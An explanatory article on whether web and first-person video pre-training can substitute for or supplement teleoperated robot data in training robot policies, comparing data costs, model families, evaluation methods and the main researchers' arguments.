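# Does general video pre-training transfer to robot control better than robot-specific training?

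## What robot policies are and what they learn from

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, the robot's joint readings and an instruction into motor commands. Developers usually train one in stages. Pre-training uses broad data, much of it made for other purposes. Some developers then add a mid-training stage, on data that resembles robot work more closely than ordinary web material does. Post-training fits the model to one robot or one task with recordings from that robot. Researchers disagree about what the broad data should be. Some expect a model to learn how the physical world moves from very large amounts of ordinary video, and then to need only a little robot data to learn to act. Others hold that skill comes mainly from recordings of robots at work. The dispute is about transfer, meaning an improvement on robot tasks from training on data from another source.

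### One control cycle

A robot arm might be given the instruction "put the cup in the box". At the start of each cycle, the policy receives the latest camera images, the angle of each joint and the text of the instruction. It outputs a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk, such as lowering the hand and starting to close the gripper around the handle. A simple controller drives the motors towards the targets set by these commands. The policy then computes the next chunk using new camera images, which may show that the cup has slid a little. The cycle repeats until the cup is in the box or somebody stops the robot.

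In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a chunk of actions Aₜ given an observation oₜ, which consists of the images, the instruction and the joint readings at time t. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot from the company Physical Intelligence that receives 50 commands a second. Each command is a list of 18 or 19 values for two arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a lifting torso, and the policy computes a chunk of 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement. Those values suit one embodiment, meaning a particular body with its arms, hands, joints, cameras and controller, and another robot would need a different list for the same task.

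Most policies learn by imitation. The developer gives the model the images and joint readings from one moment in a recording of a task, then compares the actions it predicts with the actions the robot took (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Training adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference.

Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next piece of a text, but their developers already had a stock of text. Potter puts the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words), and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that some 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Robotics has no such stock. Text also includes the next word that the model must learn to predict. A web video of someone packing a cup includes the next frame but no joint angles or motor commands, because no robot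 took part. Developers must either record those or find a way to do without them.

### Three sources of data

General web video is internet video of any subject, mostly filmed for purposes unrelated to robots. It shows things falling, folding and spilling in far more places than a laboratory could set up. It contains no motor commands and no direct measurements of force or touch. Developers partly make up for the missing commands in two ways. An inverse dynamics model infers which action leads from one image to a later one. A latent action is a compact code, learned without labels, for what changed between two frames, and a small decoder later converts it into real commands. The footage already exists, so the expense is in selecting it and in the computing power to train on it. The amount used is harder to determine. Kadam and Parsa list 38 million clips of human and web video for GR-2, a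 model that learned to generate video before it learned actions, but they complain that a large share of papers describe training data in incompatible units or do not quantify it.

First-person human video, which many papers call egocentric video, is recorded by a camera worn by someone doing a task. It shows human hands doing the sort of work a robot is meant to do, and some recordings add tracked hand positions. But in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 易 (2026) points out that video hardly conveys force and touch and that human and robot bodies differ greatly.

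Recording it is cheap. The article describes a garment worker who gets 10 yuan an hour on top of her wages for wearing a head camera, and a report on Scroll.in describes a woman who films her own chores for 20 yuan ($3) an hour. The data company Mifeng (觅蜂科技) advertised 45 yuan an hour at a product launch, according to *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* (张, 2026). 易 reports that Mifeng's basic rate is 20 yuan per usable hour and that renting the device costs 19 to 39 yuan a day.

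Preparing the footage can cost more than shooting it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert's estimate that capture costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparation 500 to 700 yuan. Preparation alone would then cost more than the selling price in 易's article, which is 100 to 300 yuan an hour for data recorded without a robot. The selling price is probably for lightly processed video, and the expert's estimate for data made to a customer's specification.

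The amount of first-person video used to train robot models has grown fast. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours, according to Kadam and Parsa, and its GR00T 2 used more than 400,000, according to 易. The retailer JD.com plans to gather ten million hours within two years.

Teleoperation data records the camera images and motor commands of a robot while a person controls it. The movements don't need to be translated from one body to another if the recorded robot is also the one that will do the work. However, every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, and Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate handling hard to record. Much of the recording is also unusable. 张 quotes He He, a JD.com vice-president, as saying that a year earlier, eight hours of teleoperation yielded one usable hour.

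That ratio largely determines the cost. *What a robot hour actually costs*, an analysis of the Chinese data industry, estimates that the labour for one usable hour costs between 265 and 2,244 yuan, before equipment, compared with a selling price of 500 to 1,000 yuan. The range is wide because it is uncertain how many usable hours a robot and its operator produce in a day. Variety is also a problem. Robot makers told Yicai Global, for *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), that purpose-built collection sites lack the complexity of real workplaces. Kadam and Parsa list about 10,000 hours for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and about 20,000 for LingBot-VLA.

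| Source | What it records | What it lacks | Rough cost per hour | Amounts in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web video | Movement of every kind | Motor commands, force, touch | No recording cost; selection and computing | 38 million clips, human and web video together (GR-2) |
| First-person human video | Human hands at work, sometimes with tracked positions | Motor commands, force, touch | 10–45 yuan to the wearer; sells at 100–300 yuan | Over 400,000 hours (GR00T 2) |
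| Teleoperation data | Images, joint readings and motor commands | Variety of places; often a sense of touch for the operator | 265–2,244 yuan in labour; sells at 500–1,000 yuan | 10,000–20,000 hours (π0, LingBot-VLA) |

At these selling prices, a teleoperated hour costs between two and ten times as much as an hour recorded without a robot. If preparation really costs another 500 to 700 yuan, most of the price advantage of recording without a robot disappears. A large supply of data also does not guarantee a capable robot. In the report carried by Scroll.in, Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, said the industry is applying the scaling logic of language models to robots. He called the idea "not a super-crazy" one, but "very unproven", referring to both teleoperation and first-person video.

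### Two families of policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that starts from a model pre-trained on images and text and then learns to output actions. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *RT-2* to describe a Google DeepMind model. Most of RT-2's web data came from WebLI, a collection of about ten billion image-text pairs in 109 languages, which the team filtered down to one billion. The robot data came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. The team divided each component of a movement into 256 steps and wrote every action as a short string of integers, so the model could output actions in the same format as text. The largest version output one to three actions a second.

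In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did roughly as well as the older RT-1, which had no such pre-training, on instructions from the training set, and about twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. But RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data. It could push a can onto a picture of a heart, an instruction that appeared in no robot recording, but it used motions from the robot data to do so. Brohan and colleagues attributed this to the narrow range of skills in the robot data and suggested videos of humans as one possible way to widen it.

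π0.5 also starts from an image-and-text model, and its web data is of a similar kind: captions, questions about pictures, and images with the positions of objects marked. Its robot data is much broader. It includes about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in some 100 homes, stationary arms in other homes, and laboratory recordings of many robot types. When Black and colleagues left out the web data, performance on chores in unfamiliar mock homes did not change by a statistically significant amount, while leaving out the data from other robots lowered it a great deal. On a different test, in which the robot had to pick out kinds of object absent from the robot data, removing the web data did clear harm. So web images and text helped π0.5 mostly with recognising what to handle, which fits the finding on RT-2.

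A world action model (WAM), also called a video-action model, starts from a model pre-trained to predict or generate video and learns to output actions as well. It either works out the actions from the predicted video or produces the two together. WAMs are related to world models, which predict how a scene will change, with or without being told the action. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* proposes that a video model already links words to physical change, whereas a VLA has to learn that link from scarce robot data.

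Both families therefore rely on general pre-training and also need a source of action data. If a VLA outperforms a WAM, that doesn't prove robot data is better than web data, because the VLA was itself pre-trained on about a billion web images.

### How researchers measure a policy

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the cup ends up in the box. This measure is harsh on long tasks, because a robot that clears three of four dishes has failed. Many researchers therefore report task progress, a score for the steps completed. In the dish-clearing test for π0.5, the robot earns a point for each of four dishes it picks up and another for each it places in the sink. A robot that picked up all four but placed none in the sink would score 50% for progress and 0% for success, so the two percentages are not comparable.

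Researchers can measure action-prediction error without running a robot. They keep some recordings out of training, have the trained model predict the next action at each moment, and measure how far each prediction is from what the operator did. This is easy to repeat for many models, which makes it convenient for plotting a scaling curve, a graph of error or performance against the amount of data, computing power or model size. But there are many good ways to pick up a cup, and the measure penalises all except the operator's. It also misses what happens when a small mistake moves the robot into a position that no recording contains.

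Simulation is a middle option that provides complete trials cheaply, but its friction and lighting are only approximate. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Tests on real robots are more convincing but slow. Black and colleagues ran ten trials per task for each policy, many of them minutes long, and alternated between policies so that a change in the room would affect all of them. They also tested the robot on chores it had trained on, in homes it had never entered. People call such a test zero-shot, but the term is unclear unless one specifies what was new, which in this case was the homes.

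Chance can strongly affect a success rate measured over a small number of trials. If the robot puts the cup in the box 12 times out of 20, its success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, runs from about 39% to 78%. Another policy that succeeds 15 times out of 20 has an interval from about 53% to 89%, and two equally good policies could easily differ by three successes. With 120 successes in 200 trials, the first interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%. It would still cover only chance variation among trials of the same kind, and the true rate with a different cup or kitchen could be well outside it.

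### Four questions in one

Whether general video "transfers better" than robot data can mean at least four things:

1. Which data is worth more per hour?
2. Which is worth more at the scale available?
3. Does video replace robot data, or supplement it?
4. Do video-based policies beat language-based ones?

The answers can conflict. Suppose one hour of teleoperation were worth 50 hours of first-person video. Robot data would be far more valuable per hour, but 20,000 hours of it would equal only one million hours of video, and JD.com's planned ten million hours of video would be worth ten times as much. A real exchange rate would not stay fixed, since repetitive footage adds less and less. Neither comparison would show whether the robot could manage without any teleoperation.

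An experiment that adds video while keeping the robot data constant can show that video supplements robot data. Showing that video can replace robot data requires removing robot data and finding that performance holds. Results on the fourth question are the easiest to misread, because a WAM and a VLA may differ in size, robot data and training method as well as in pre-training, and any of these could explain why one performs better. NVIDIA presents its case for video models as a set of hypotheses, supported by simulation and a few early results on real robots but not by clean matched comparisons.

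## The argument for general video and the argument for robot data

NVIDIA's hypotheses are part of a longer argument that several companies and researchers made in 2025 and 2026. It has four premises:

1. Robot data is scarce.
2. Ordinary video is abundant and varied.
3. A model cannot predict video well unless it learns how things move and what happens when they touch.
4. A model that has learned this needs only a little robot data to connect its predictions to motor commands.

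If all four hold, developers should do most of their pre-training on video and save robot data for the end. Few people dispute that robot data is scarce and video is abundant. They disagree about whether predicting video teaches a model about motion and contact, and whether adding actions then takes little further training.

### Who argues for video

*VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026) summarises an April 2026 talk by Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA. Fan expects robotics to repeat the history of language models. A robot model would first learn to predict the next state of the world instead of the next word, then learn actions from a much smaller dataset, and finally improve by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Fan argues that teleoperation cannot supply enough data, because each robot yields at most 24 hours of data a day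 and in practice about three.

Fan cites Veo 3, a video generator from Google, as evidence that models can learn physics from video. Its videos show plausible gravity, buoyancy and reflections, although nobody programmed these in. "Physics emerge by predicting the next blob of pixels at scale," Fan said. He also gave a counterexample, which he called "physics slop". Veo 3 can solve a maze by generating a video of the solution, but the solution sometimes ignores the maze's geometry. Fan thinks VLAs are good at "knowledge and nouns" and weak at "physics and verbs", because most of their parameters are used for language. This is consistent with RT-2, which learned no new movements from its web data.

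Danijar Hafner's company Embo (2026) announced its plan in November, along with $110 million in funding. It intends to pre-train one model from scratch on internet video, fine-tune it on recordings from its own humanoid robots, and then apply reinforcement learning. The company also wants the robot to practise inside scenes that the video model generates. It has published no results yet.

Rhoda AI already has robots at work. Its chief executive, Jagdeep Singh, told The Robot Report that robotics needs "models that understand how the world moves" (*Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video*, 2026). Rhoda pre-trains on hundreds of millions of videos and says that a new task then often takes as little as ten hours of teleoperation. The RoboPapers podcast episode *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* gives 20 hours. Both figures are for one task, so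 a robot with a hundred skills could still need one or two thousand hours unless the skills share data.

Chen Jianyu, founder of the humanoid maker Robot Era, said that video "contains much richer information about physical interactions" than language does (闫, 2026, *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up*). In the same interview, he called the lack of good data from working robots one of the industry's major problems and said the company collects such data from its robots in logistics. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann of MIT says that "language is the wrong language for embodied intelligence" because the physical world is continuous and text is not.

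Much of this is an argument for video over language and doesn't address how video compares with robot data. Fan also expects first-person human video, rather than general web video, to become the main source of robot training data and to make teleoperation negligible within a year or two.

Supporters of general video draw heavily on Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that exploit more computing power had overtaken methods with human knowledge built in. Learning physics by predicting video follows that advice, since nobody has to write down the laws of friction. But Sutton's argument doesn't establish which data is best. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, also invokes Sutton but instead proposes large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning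 in traditional simulators.

Vedder's history of language models offers some support for web video. Vedder argues that scraping the web worked because almost every new page contained something new, so models could not simply memorise their data. Web video is varied in the same way, unlike a hundred recordings of the same towel. But the web also contained a lot of rubbish. Cleaning reduced one well-known scrape from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, and there is little reason to expect web video to be cleaner.

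### The formula behind the argument

The claim that a little robot data is enough has a simple mathematical form:

p(action | image, goal) = Σ p(action | image, future) × p(future | image, goal)

The sum is over possible futures, each a short video. The term p(future | image, goal) gives the probability of each future when somebody is pursuing the goal. An inverse dynamics model computes the term p(action | image, future).

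Suppose the goal is to put a cup in a box, and the forecast gives a 70% chance that the hand takes the cup by the handle and a 30% chance that it takes the rim. If a certain arm movement has a probability of 0.9 given the handle grasp and 0.1 given the rim grasp, the policy should choose it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Real systems rarely add up all the futures, and many instead generate one and work out the action from it.

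Web video can train a model to forecast what happens next, because it shows how scenes change and often has a caption that describes the goal. It cannot train a robot's inverse dynamics, the mapping from movements to the commands that produce them, because it does not record commands. Only recordings from a robot can do that, but the robot need not be doing useful work, since even waving its arm in front of its camera produces matching pairs of movements and commands.

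The hope is that forecasting the video is harder than working out the robot's commands. There are dozens of good ways to clear a table, but usually only a narrow range of commands will move the gripper from its position in one frame to its position in the next. *mimic-video* (2025), which describes a policy that leaves planning to a video model, calls finding these commands, known as inverse dynamics, the "far simpler" problem. NVIDIA traces the approach to UniPi, a 2023 model, and adds that π0.7, a successor to π0.5, trains faster when given an image of the desired result.

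The formula assumes that the goal adds no information about the action once the image and the future are known. Without that assumption, the rules of probability require the inverse dynamics term to include the goal, as p(action | image, future, goal). The instruction "hold it gently" breaks the assumption because it changes the right command without necessarily changing the pictures.

The forecast also has to show the robot in question, and web video mostly shows people. NVIDIA tested this with Veo 3.1, giving it a single frame of a robot arm beside a toaster and an instruction to push the lever and then pick up an orange. The arm in the generated video moved smoothly and approached the two objects in the right order. However, it did not push the lever fully down, and at times seemed to pull it up. The two-fingered gripper also turned into a four-fingered hand, for which an inverse dynamics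 model of the real gripper would have no sensible command. This was one attempt with one prompt, but it suggests that the video model had learned the general course of a movement better than the details of contact. It also suggests a second use for robot data, which is to train the video model on what this robot looks like and can do.

So even if every premise is true, the argument supports using less robot data, but not using none. Embo and Rhoda both include a robot training stage in their plans.

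### Pixels or features

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, agrees that machines should learn about the world by watching it, but he objects to predicting pixels. At a 2026 workshop on world models, he presented joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) as the correct way to build such models, according to aadimnepal, who attended.

In a JEPA, an encoder E turns each piece of video into a list of numbers, called features. A predictor P then estimates the features of a later piece from those of an earlier one. Training reduces the distance between P(E(now)) and E(later), whereas a pixel model is trained to reduce the distance between a predicted image and the real one. If somebody puts down a cup in front of a window, the pixel model has to predict the leaves moving outside as well as the cup. The encoder in a JEPA can leave out the leaves, which nobody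 can predict exactly and which the robot doesn't need.

That freedom would let an encoder give every image the same features, making prediction perfect but useless, so developers must take special measures to prevent it. An encoder could also discard something small that matters, such as the gap between a plug and a socket. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) defends generative models, arguing that a world model should simulate every possibility an agent could act on. But predicting pixels is difficult in practice. Sitzmann told MIT CSAIL that if a transformer, the standard design for language models, is simply used to predict the next pixels, the output soon turns into noise. His group developed a training method called Diffusion Forcing to deal with this.

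Researchers could test whether models should predict pixels or features by training one model of each kind, equal in size, on the same video and giving both the same robot data. If the feature model controls the robot better, LeCun is right that features are the better target. Neither result would weaken the argument for using video as training data.

### Forces that a camera does not record

A more serious difficulty is that inverse dynamics cannot always recover the action from video. Suppose a robot pinches a 300-gram ceramic mug between two rubber fingers and lifts it. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons or the mug will slip. Grips of 5 and 20 newtons both hold it, and because the mug does not visibly bend, the two lifts look the same on camera. So p(action | image, future) is spread over both grips, however much video the forecasting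 model was trained on. Predicting features would not help, because identical images have identical features.

This is harmless with the mug, since either grip works. With a thin glass that cracks at 15 newtons, the pictures do differ, because the tight grip breaks the glass. A robot aiming for an intact glass can rule out the tight grip, provided it has learned from its robot data how hard it can squeeze thin glass.

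An opaque bottle is a hard case if it weighs 50 grams when empty and 1,050 grams when full. The minimum grip is about 0.5 newtons for the empty bottle and 10.3 for the full one. The first image and the desired future are the same in both cases, but the full bottle needs about twenty times the force. A model that receives only images cannot determine which force to use before the lift. It can grip hard every time, which crushes a soft bottle, or it can monitor the images for slipping and tighten its grip. A robot with touch sensors could detect the slip as it begins.

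Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, focuses on the force information that video lacks in his 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. He starts with speech and image recognition, two successes that advocates of video training want to repeat. He argues that speech recognition systems learned from processed rather than raw sound. Engineers first cut the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques from the telephone industry that preserved what a human listener needs. Image recognition relied on networks modelled on the structure of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. People already knew how to record sound and images, store them and play them back to another person, which nobody can do with touch.

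Brooks then shows how much people depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. But the videos show only one person, and she did light the match. She could still feel forces through her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. The videos are therefore better evidence of how touch speeds up a skill than of whether a robot could learn one without it.

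Brooks aims the essay mainly at Figure and Tesla, which were training humanoids on first-person video, but his objection also applies to most teleoperation, because operators feel little. He cites an estimate by his colleague Benjie Holson that the resulting precision is one to three centimetres. Brooks wants recordings that include touch, such as those from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, where a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's fingers and records what it touches.

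Teleoperation data contains one indirect measure of force that video lacks. If the operator tells the gripper to close to two centimetres around a bottle four centimetres wide, the motor keeps pushing, and the difference between the commanded and the actual width indicates how hard. A policy can learn from that difference even without a touch sensor.

The best reply to Brooks is that the robot data can include touch. The inverse dynamics term becomes p(action | image, future, touch), and the forecast still comes from video. Because a video forecast is a kind of plan, this would also partly answer his complaint that robot policies map each moment's sensations straight to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. But it is unclear how much touch data the robot would need. If it needs a great deal, the premise that actions can be added with little robot data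 fails for dexterous work.

A test should use tasks in which the robot cannot see the forces involved, such as lighting matches or lifting opaque bottles. If the success rate keeps rising as developers add video, and touch sensors make little difference, Brooks is wrong. If the success rate levels off and a few hours of touch data raise it again, he is right. Folding towels would not settle the question, because the robot can see most of what it needs.

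### Substitute data

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, raises an objection to human video that would apply even if cameras could record force. Levine's 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* groups human video with simulation and hand-held grippers as surrogate data, or substitutes for recordings of the real robot. The title compares these substitutes to a spork, which replaces a spoon and a fork but does neither job well.

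To train a robot on surrogate data such as video of people, a developer has to decide which human actions correspond to the robot's, for instance which finger positions count as a closed gripper. The data is useful only where it shows behaviour that the robot can also perform, and that looks similar enough to the robot's version for the model to treat the two as the same. Levine argues that this overlap shrinks as models improve, because a better model can better distinguish a hand from a gripper. The developer can hide the differences, for example by editing a robot arm over the human one, but this also removes information that the model could have used. He concludes that surrogate data should supplement real robot data but cannot replace it.

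One reader who commented on the essay pointed out that tennis players acquire most of their skill from drills, which are a surrogate for matches, so the question is how much experience of the real task a learner needs. Another argued that a five-fingered robot hand is more like a human hand than like a two-fingered gripper. If so, human video might match a humanoid better than much of the existing robot data does.

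A third reader draws a comparison with language models, which can easily tell French from English yet apply what they learned in one to the other. Being able to distinguish two kinds of data evidently does not prevent transfer between them. It is uncertain whether the same is true of bodies, since a French sentence usually has an English equivalent, but some hand movements have no equivalent for a gripper.

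Part of the objection doesn't apply to WAMs, because nobody has to specify which finger position corresponds to a closed gripper. But the mismatch between hands and grippers can still appear in the predicted video, as it did when Veo showed the robot with a four-fingered hand.

The two views make opposite predictions about how larger models trained on the same mixture would perform on tasks that appear in the human video but not in the robot data. Performance on those tasks should stall or fall if the overlap shrinks as Levine argues, and rise if the comparison with languages holds.

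### The size of the gap

Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, collected in less than a year. At one year of data per year, collecting an equal amount of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

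A year has 8,766 hours, so 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. At three words to every four tokens, someone who reads 240 words a minute without a break reads about 19,000 tokens an hour, or about 17 trillion tokens in 100,000 years. That is a realistic amount for a recent language model. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article about GR00T 2, gives more recent robot figures.

| Data | Source | Hours | Years | 100,000 years is larger by a factor of |
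|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in 2025 | Goldberg | 8,800 | 1 | 100,000 |
| GR00T 2, teleoperation | 易 | 23,500 | 2.7 | 37,000 |
| Parcel-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics | Goldberg | 193,000 | 22 | 4,500 |
| GR00T 2, first-person human video | 易 | 403,000 | 46 | 2,200 |
| All of YouTube | Goldberg | 307 million | 35,000 | 3 |

The weakest assumption behind the forecast of 100,000 years is that data collection never speeds up. If the total started at one year of data and doubled annually, it would pass 100,000 years of data in 17 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording eight hours a day, would collect that much in about 30 years.

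Another assumption is that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a person would need to read a current model's training text, but nobody knows whether it does. By the same conversion, the 300 billion tokens that Potter gives for GPT-3 come to only about 1,800 years, and GPT-3 was already a capable general model. The data's variety matters as well as its quantity. Ambi, which Goldberg co-founded, has 22 years of data, but all of it comes from handling parcels.

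The estimate also gives video no value. Goldberg's reason is that precise three-dimensional movements of fingers and objects are extremely difficult to recover from flat images, and he does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview with him, lists friction as another reason robot data is so hard to replace.

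The reply is that a video model doesn't need to recover those movements, because it predicts images and inverse dynamics supplies the commands. Even a tiny value per hour would then add up. If an hour of YouTube were worth one ten-thousandth of an hour of teleoperation, all of YouTube would still be worth 3.5 years of teleoperation, more than the total in GR00T 2. But this calculation applies only to what video can teach, and extra footage doesn't help with the parts of a task that depend on forces no camera records.

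Goldberg accepts that Sutton's lesson will eventually hold for robots, but disagrees about how long that will take. He thinks the fastest route is to combine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and then collect data while they work. His examples are Ambi's machines and Waymo's driverless taxis. Levine expects a similar "self-improvement flywheel", and in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, his median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own is 2030. Chen's plan for Robot Era relies on the same loop, although he favours video-based models.

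Researchers could test the two camps' claims by measuring how many hours of robot data a new task needs to reach a fixed success rate as the amount of video in pre-training grows. If ten times more video cut the requirement from 20 hours to 10, and another tenfold increase cut it to 5, video would be closing the gap that Goldberg describes. If the requirement stayed near 20 hours, robot data would remain the bottleneck no matter how much video developers added.

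## How a video model is turned into a robot controller

Developers use four main methods to get numerical motor commands from a video model, which outputs images. Most developers start from a video diffusion model, the design behind most text-to-video generators. The methods use robot data at different stages and have different points of failure, but all of them must run fast enough to control a moving arm.

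### Training a video diffusion model

Raw video is too large to model directly, since a clip of 81 frames at 640 by 480 pixels contains about 75 million colour values. Developers therefore train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a clip and the other reconstructs it. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a paper by researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes an autoencoder that shrinks video by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width, and stores 16 values at each remaining position. The 81-frame clip becomes 21 frames of 60 by 80 positions, or about 1.6 million numbers, called latents.

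The video model then learns to remove noise from latents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, give the loss for flow matching, the usual method:

L(θ) = E ‖v(x, τ, c; θ) − (z − ε)‖², where x = (1 − τ)ε + τz

z stands for the latents of a real clip and ε for random noise of the same size. τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the mixture x, which is pure noise at τ = 0 and the clean clip at τ = 1. The condition c is a caption, often with the first frame. The network v, with parameters θ, receives x, τ and c and outputs a direction for every latent value. That direction should match z − ε, the straight line from the noise to the clip. The squared double bars give the sum of the squared errors, and E averages over clips, noise and values of τ.

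If a single latent value has z = 0.8 and ε = −0.4, then at τ = 0.25, x is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the clean value. To generate a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and takes several short steps, because the early directions are only rough estimates. Each step requires running the whole network, so video models are slow.

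The loss doesn't include motor commands, so captioned web video is enough to train the model. But the loss weights all latent values equally. If a finger touches a cup in a 3-by-3 area of latent positions, the contact takes up 9 of the frame's 4,800 positions, or 0.2%. That may be one reason Veo moved the arm smoothly to the toaster but got the lever wrong.

### Making a video plan and reading off the actions

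*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, which controls a robot with two networks. The first, a video diffusion model, takes the current camera image and an instruction and generates a video of the robot doing the task. It starts with a few widely spaced frames and then fills in the ones between. To keep the table and objects from changing during the video, Du and colleagues gave the model the current image again alongside every frame. The second network, a small inverse dynamics model, converts the video into commands.

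In one simulated test, UniPi had to colour blocks by putting them in bowls and then arrange them as instructed. On instructions absent from training, it completed 60% of the tasks that named a place for a block and 46% of those that specified its position relative to another block. The best of four alternatives completed 13% and 10%. But the video model was trained on 200,000 videos of a scripted robot in the simulator, so the result supports planning in video but does not show transfer from web video.

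*Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a version of UniPi whose video model was trained for 270,000 steps on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person human video, and for another 200,000 on robot video. The inverse dynamics model was trained only on robot recordings.

Errors can begin in the video model's plan or in the inverse dynamics model. When Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) tested UniPi in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, its video model often generated wrong plans for longer tasks. The inverse dynamics model was trained on real frames and may give poor commands for generated ones. To save computation, Du and colleagues had the robot execute the whole plan without new camera images, so it could not adjust if a block slid out of place.

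A pair of frames, even a perfect one, may not be enough to determine the command. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* that the command can depend on whether the robot has already grasped an object. Their WAM, Ant Group's LingBot-VA (a different model from LingBot-VLA), therefore also gives its inverse dynamics network the earlier frames and commands.

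### Generating video and actions together

Cosmos Policy has no separate inverse dynamics model. Its developers started from Cosmos-Predict2, an NVIDIA video model with two billion parameters, and left its architecture unchanged. They put the robot's data into the video as extra frames. For a robot with three cameras, the model processes 11 latent frames:

- a blank frame, the current joint readings and three current images
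- the action chunk
- the future joint readings, three future images and a value, which estimates how well the task will end

A chunk of 50 commands with 14 values each contains only 700 numbers. The software scales them to between −1 and 1 and copies them until they fill a latent frame. After denoising, it averages the copies to recover the commands.

Let o be the current images and joint readings, a the action chunk, o′ the images and readings after the chunk, and V the value. The joint loss is then, in effect:

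L = ½ D(a, o′, V | o) + ¼ D(o′, V | o, a) + ¼ D(V | o, a, o′)

D(y | g) = E ‖d(y + n; σ, g, c) − y‖²

In the second line, y stands for the frames to predict and g for the frames the model receives without noise. The noise n has standard deviation σ, c is the instruction, and d is the network's estimate of the clean frames. This differs slightly from flow matching, where the network outputs a direction towards the clean frames. The first term of L trains a policy, the second a world model, and the third an estimator of success. The fractions are each term's share of each training batch.

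One set of weights does all three jobs. These weights come from video pre-training, and training on demonstrations from the target robot then updates all of them. For a real two-armed robot, 185 demonstrations of four tasks, including folding a shirt and putting a sweet in a zip bag, were enough for an average progress score of 93.6%.

Training a video model to predict future observations as well as actions improves robot control, even if the robot discards the predicted observations. In simulated kitchens, a model trained to predict both succeeded in 62.5% of trials, compared with 44.4% for one trained to predict only actions. Both started from the same video model, so the gap comes from the training objective, not the web video.

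Denoising errors too small to spoil an image can make a gripper miss when they occur in a command. *Cosmos Policy* reports that the model's actions were inaccurate because the original video model had trained too little at high noise levels, where generation begins. The developers corrected this by drawing 30% of the training noise levels from a wider range. The commands also may not produce the images that the model generates alongside them.

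### Learning actions from unlabelled video

Ye and colleagues' method, LAPA, pre-trains a policy on latent actions. An encoder receives two frames a fixed interval apart and outputs a short code, the latent action. A decoder must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and this code. The code has four symbols with eight possible values each, which allows only 8⁴ = 4,096 codes. These are too few to describe an image, so the encoder has to use them to describe what changed between the frames. In videos of several different robots, the code 1-1-3-2 corresponded to a movement down and to the left.

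Ye and colleagues then labelled all their videos with codes and trained a vision-language model with seven billion parameters to predict the code from the current image and an instruction. Finally, they replaced the layer that outputs codes with one that outputs motor commands, and trained the model on 150 robot demonstrations per task. LAPA is thus a vision-language model, not a video diffusion model. Most of its weights are learned first from text, images and video, and then from the codes. The new output layer is learned from the robot data, which also adjusts the language model.

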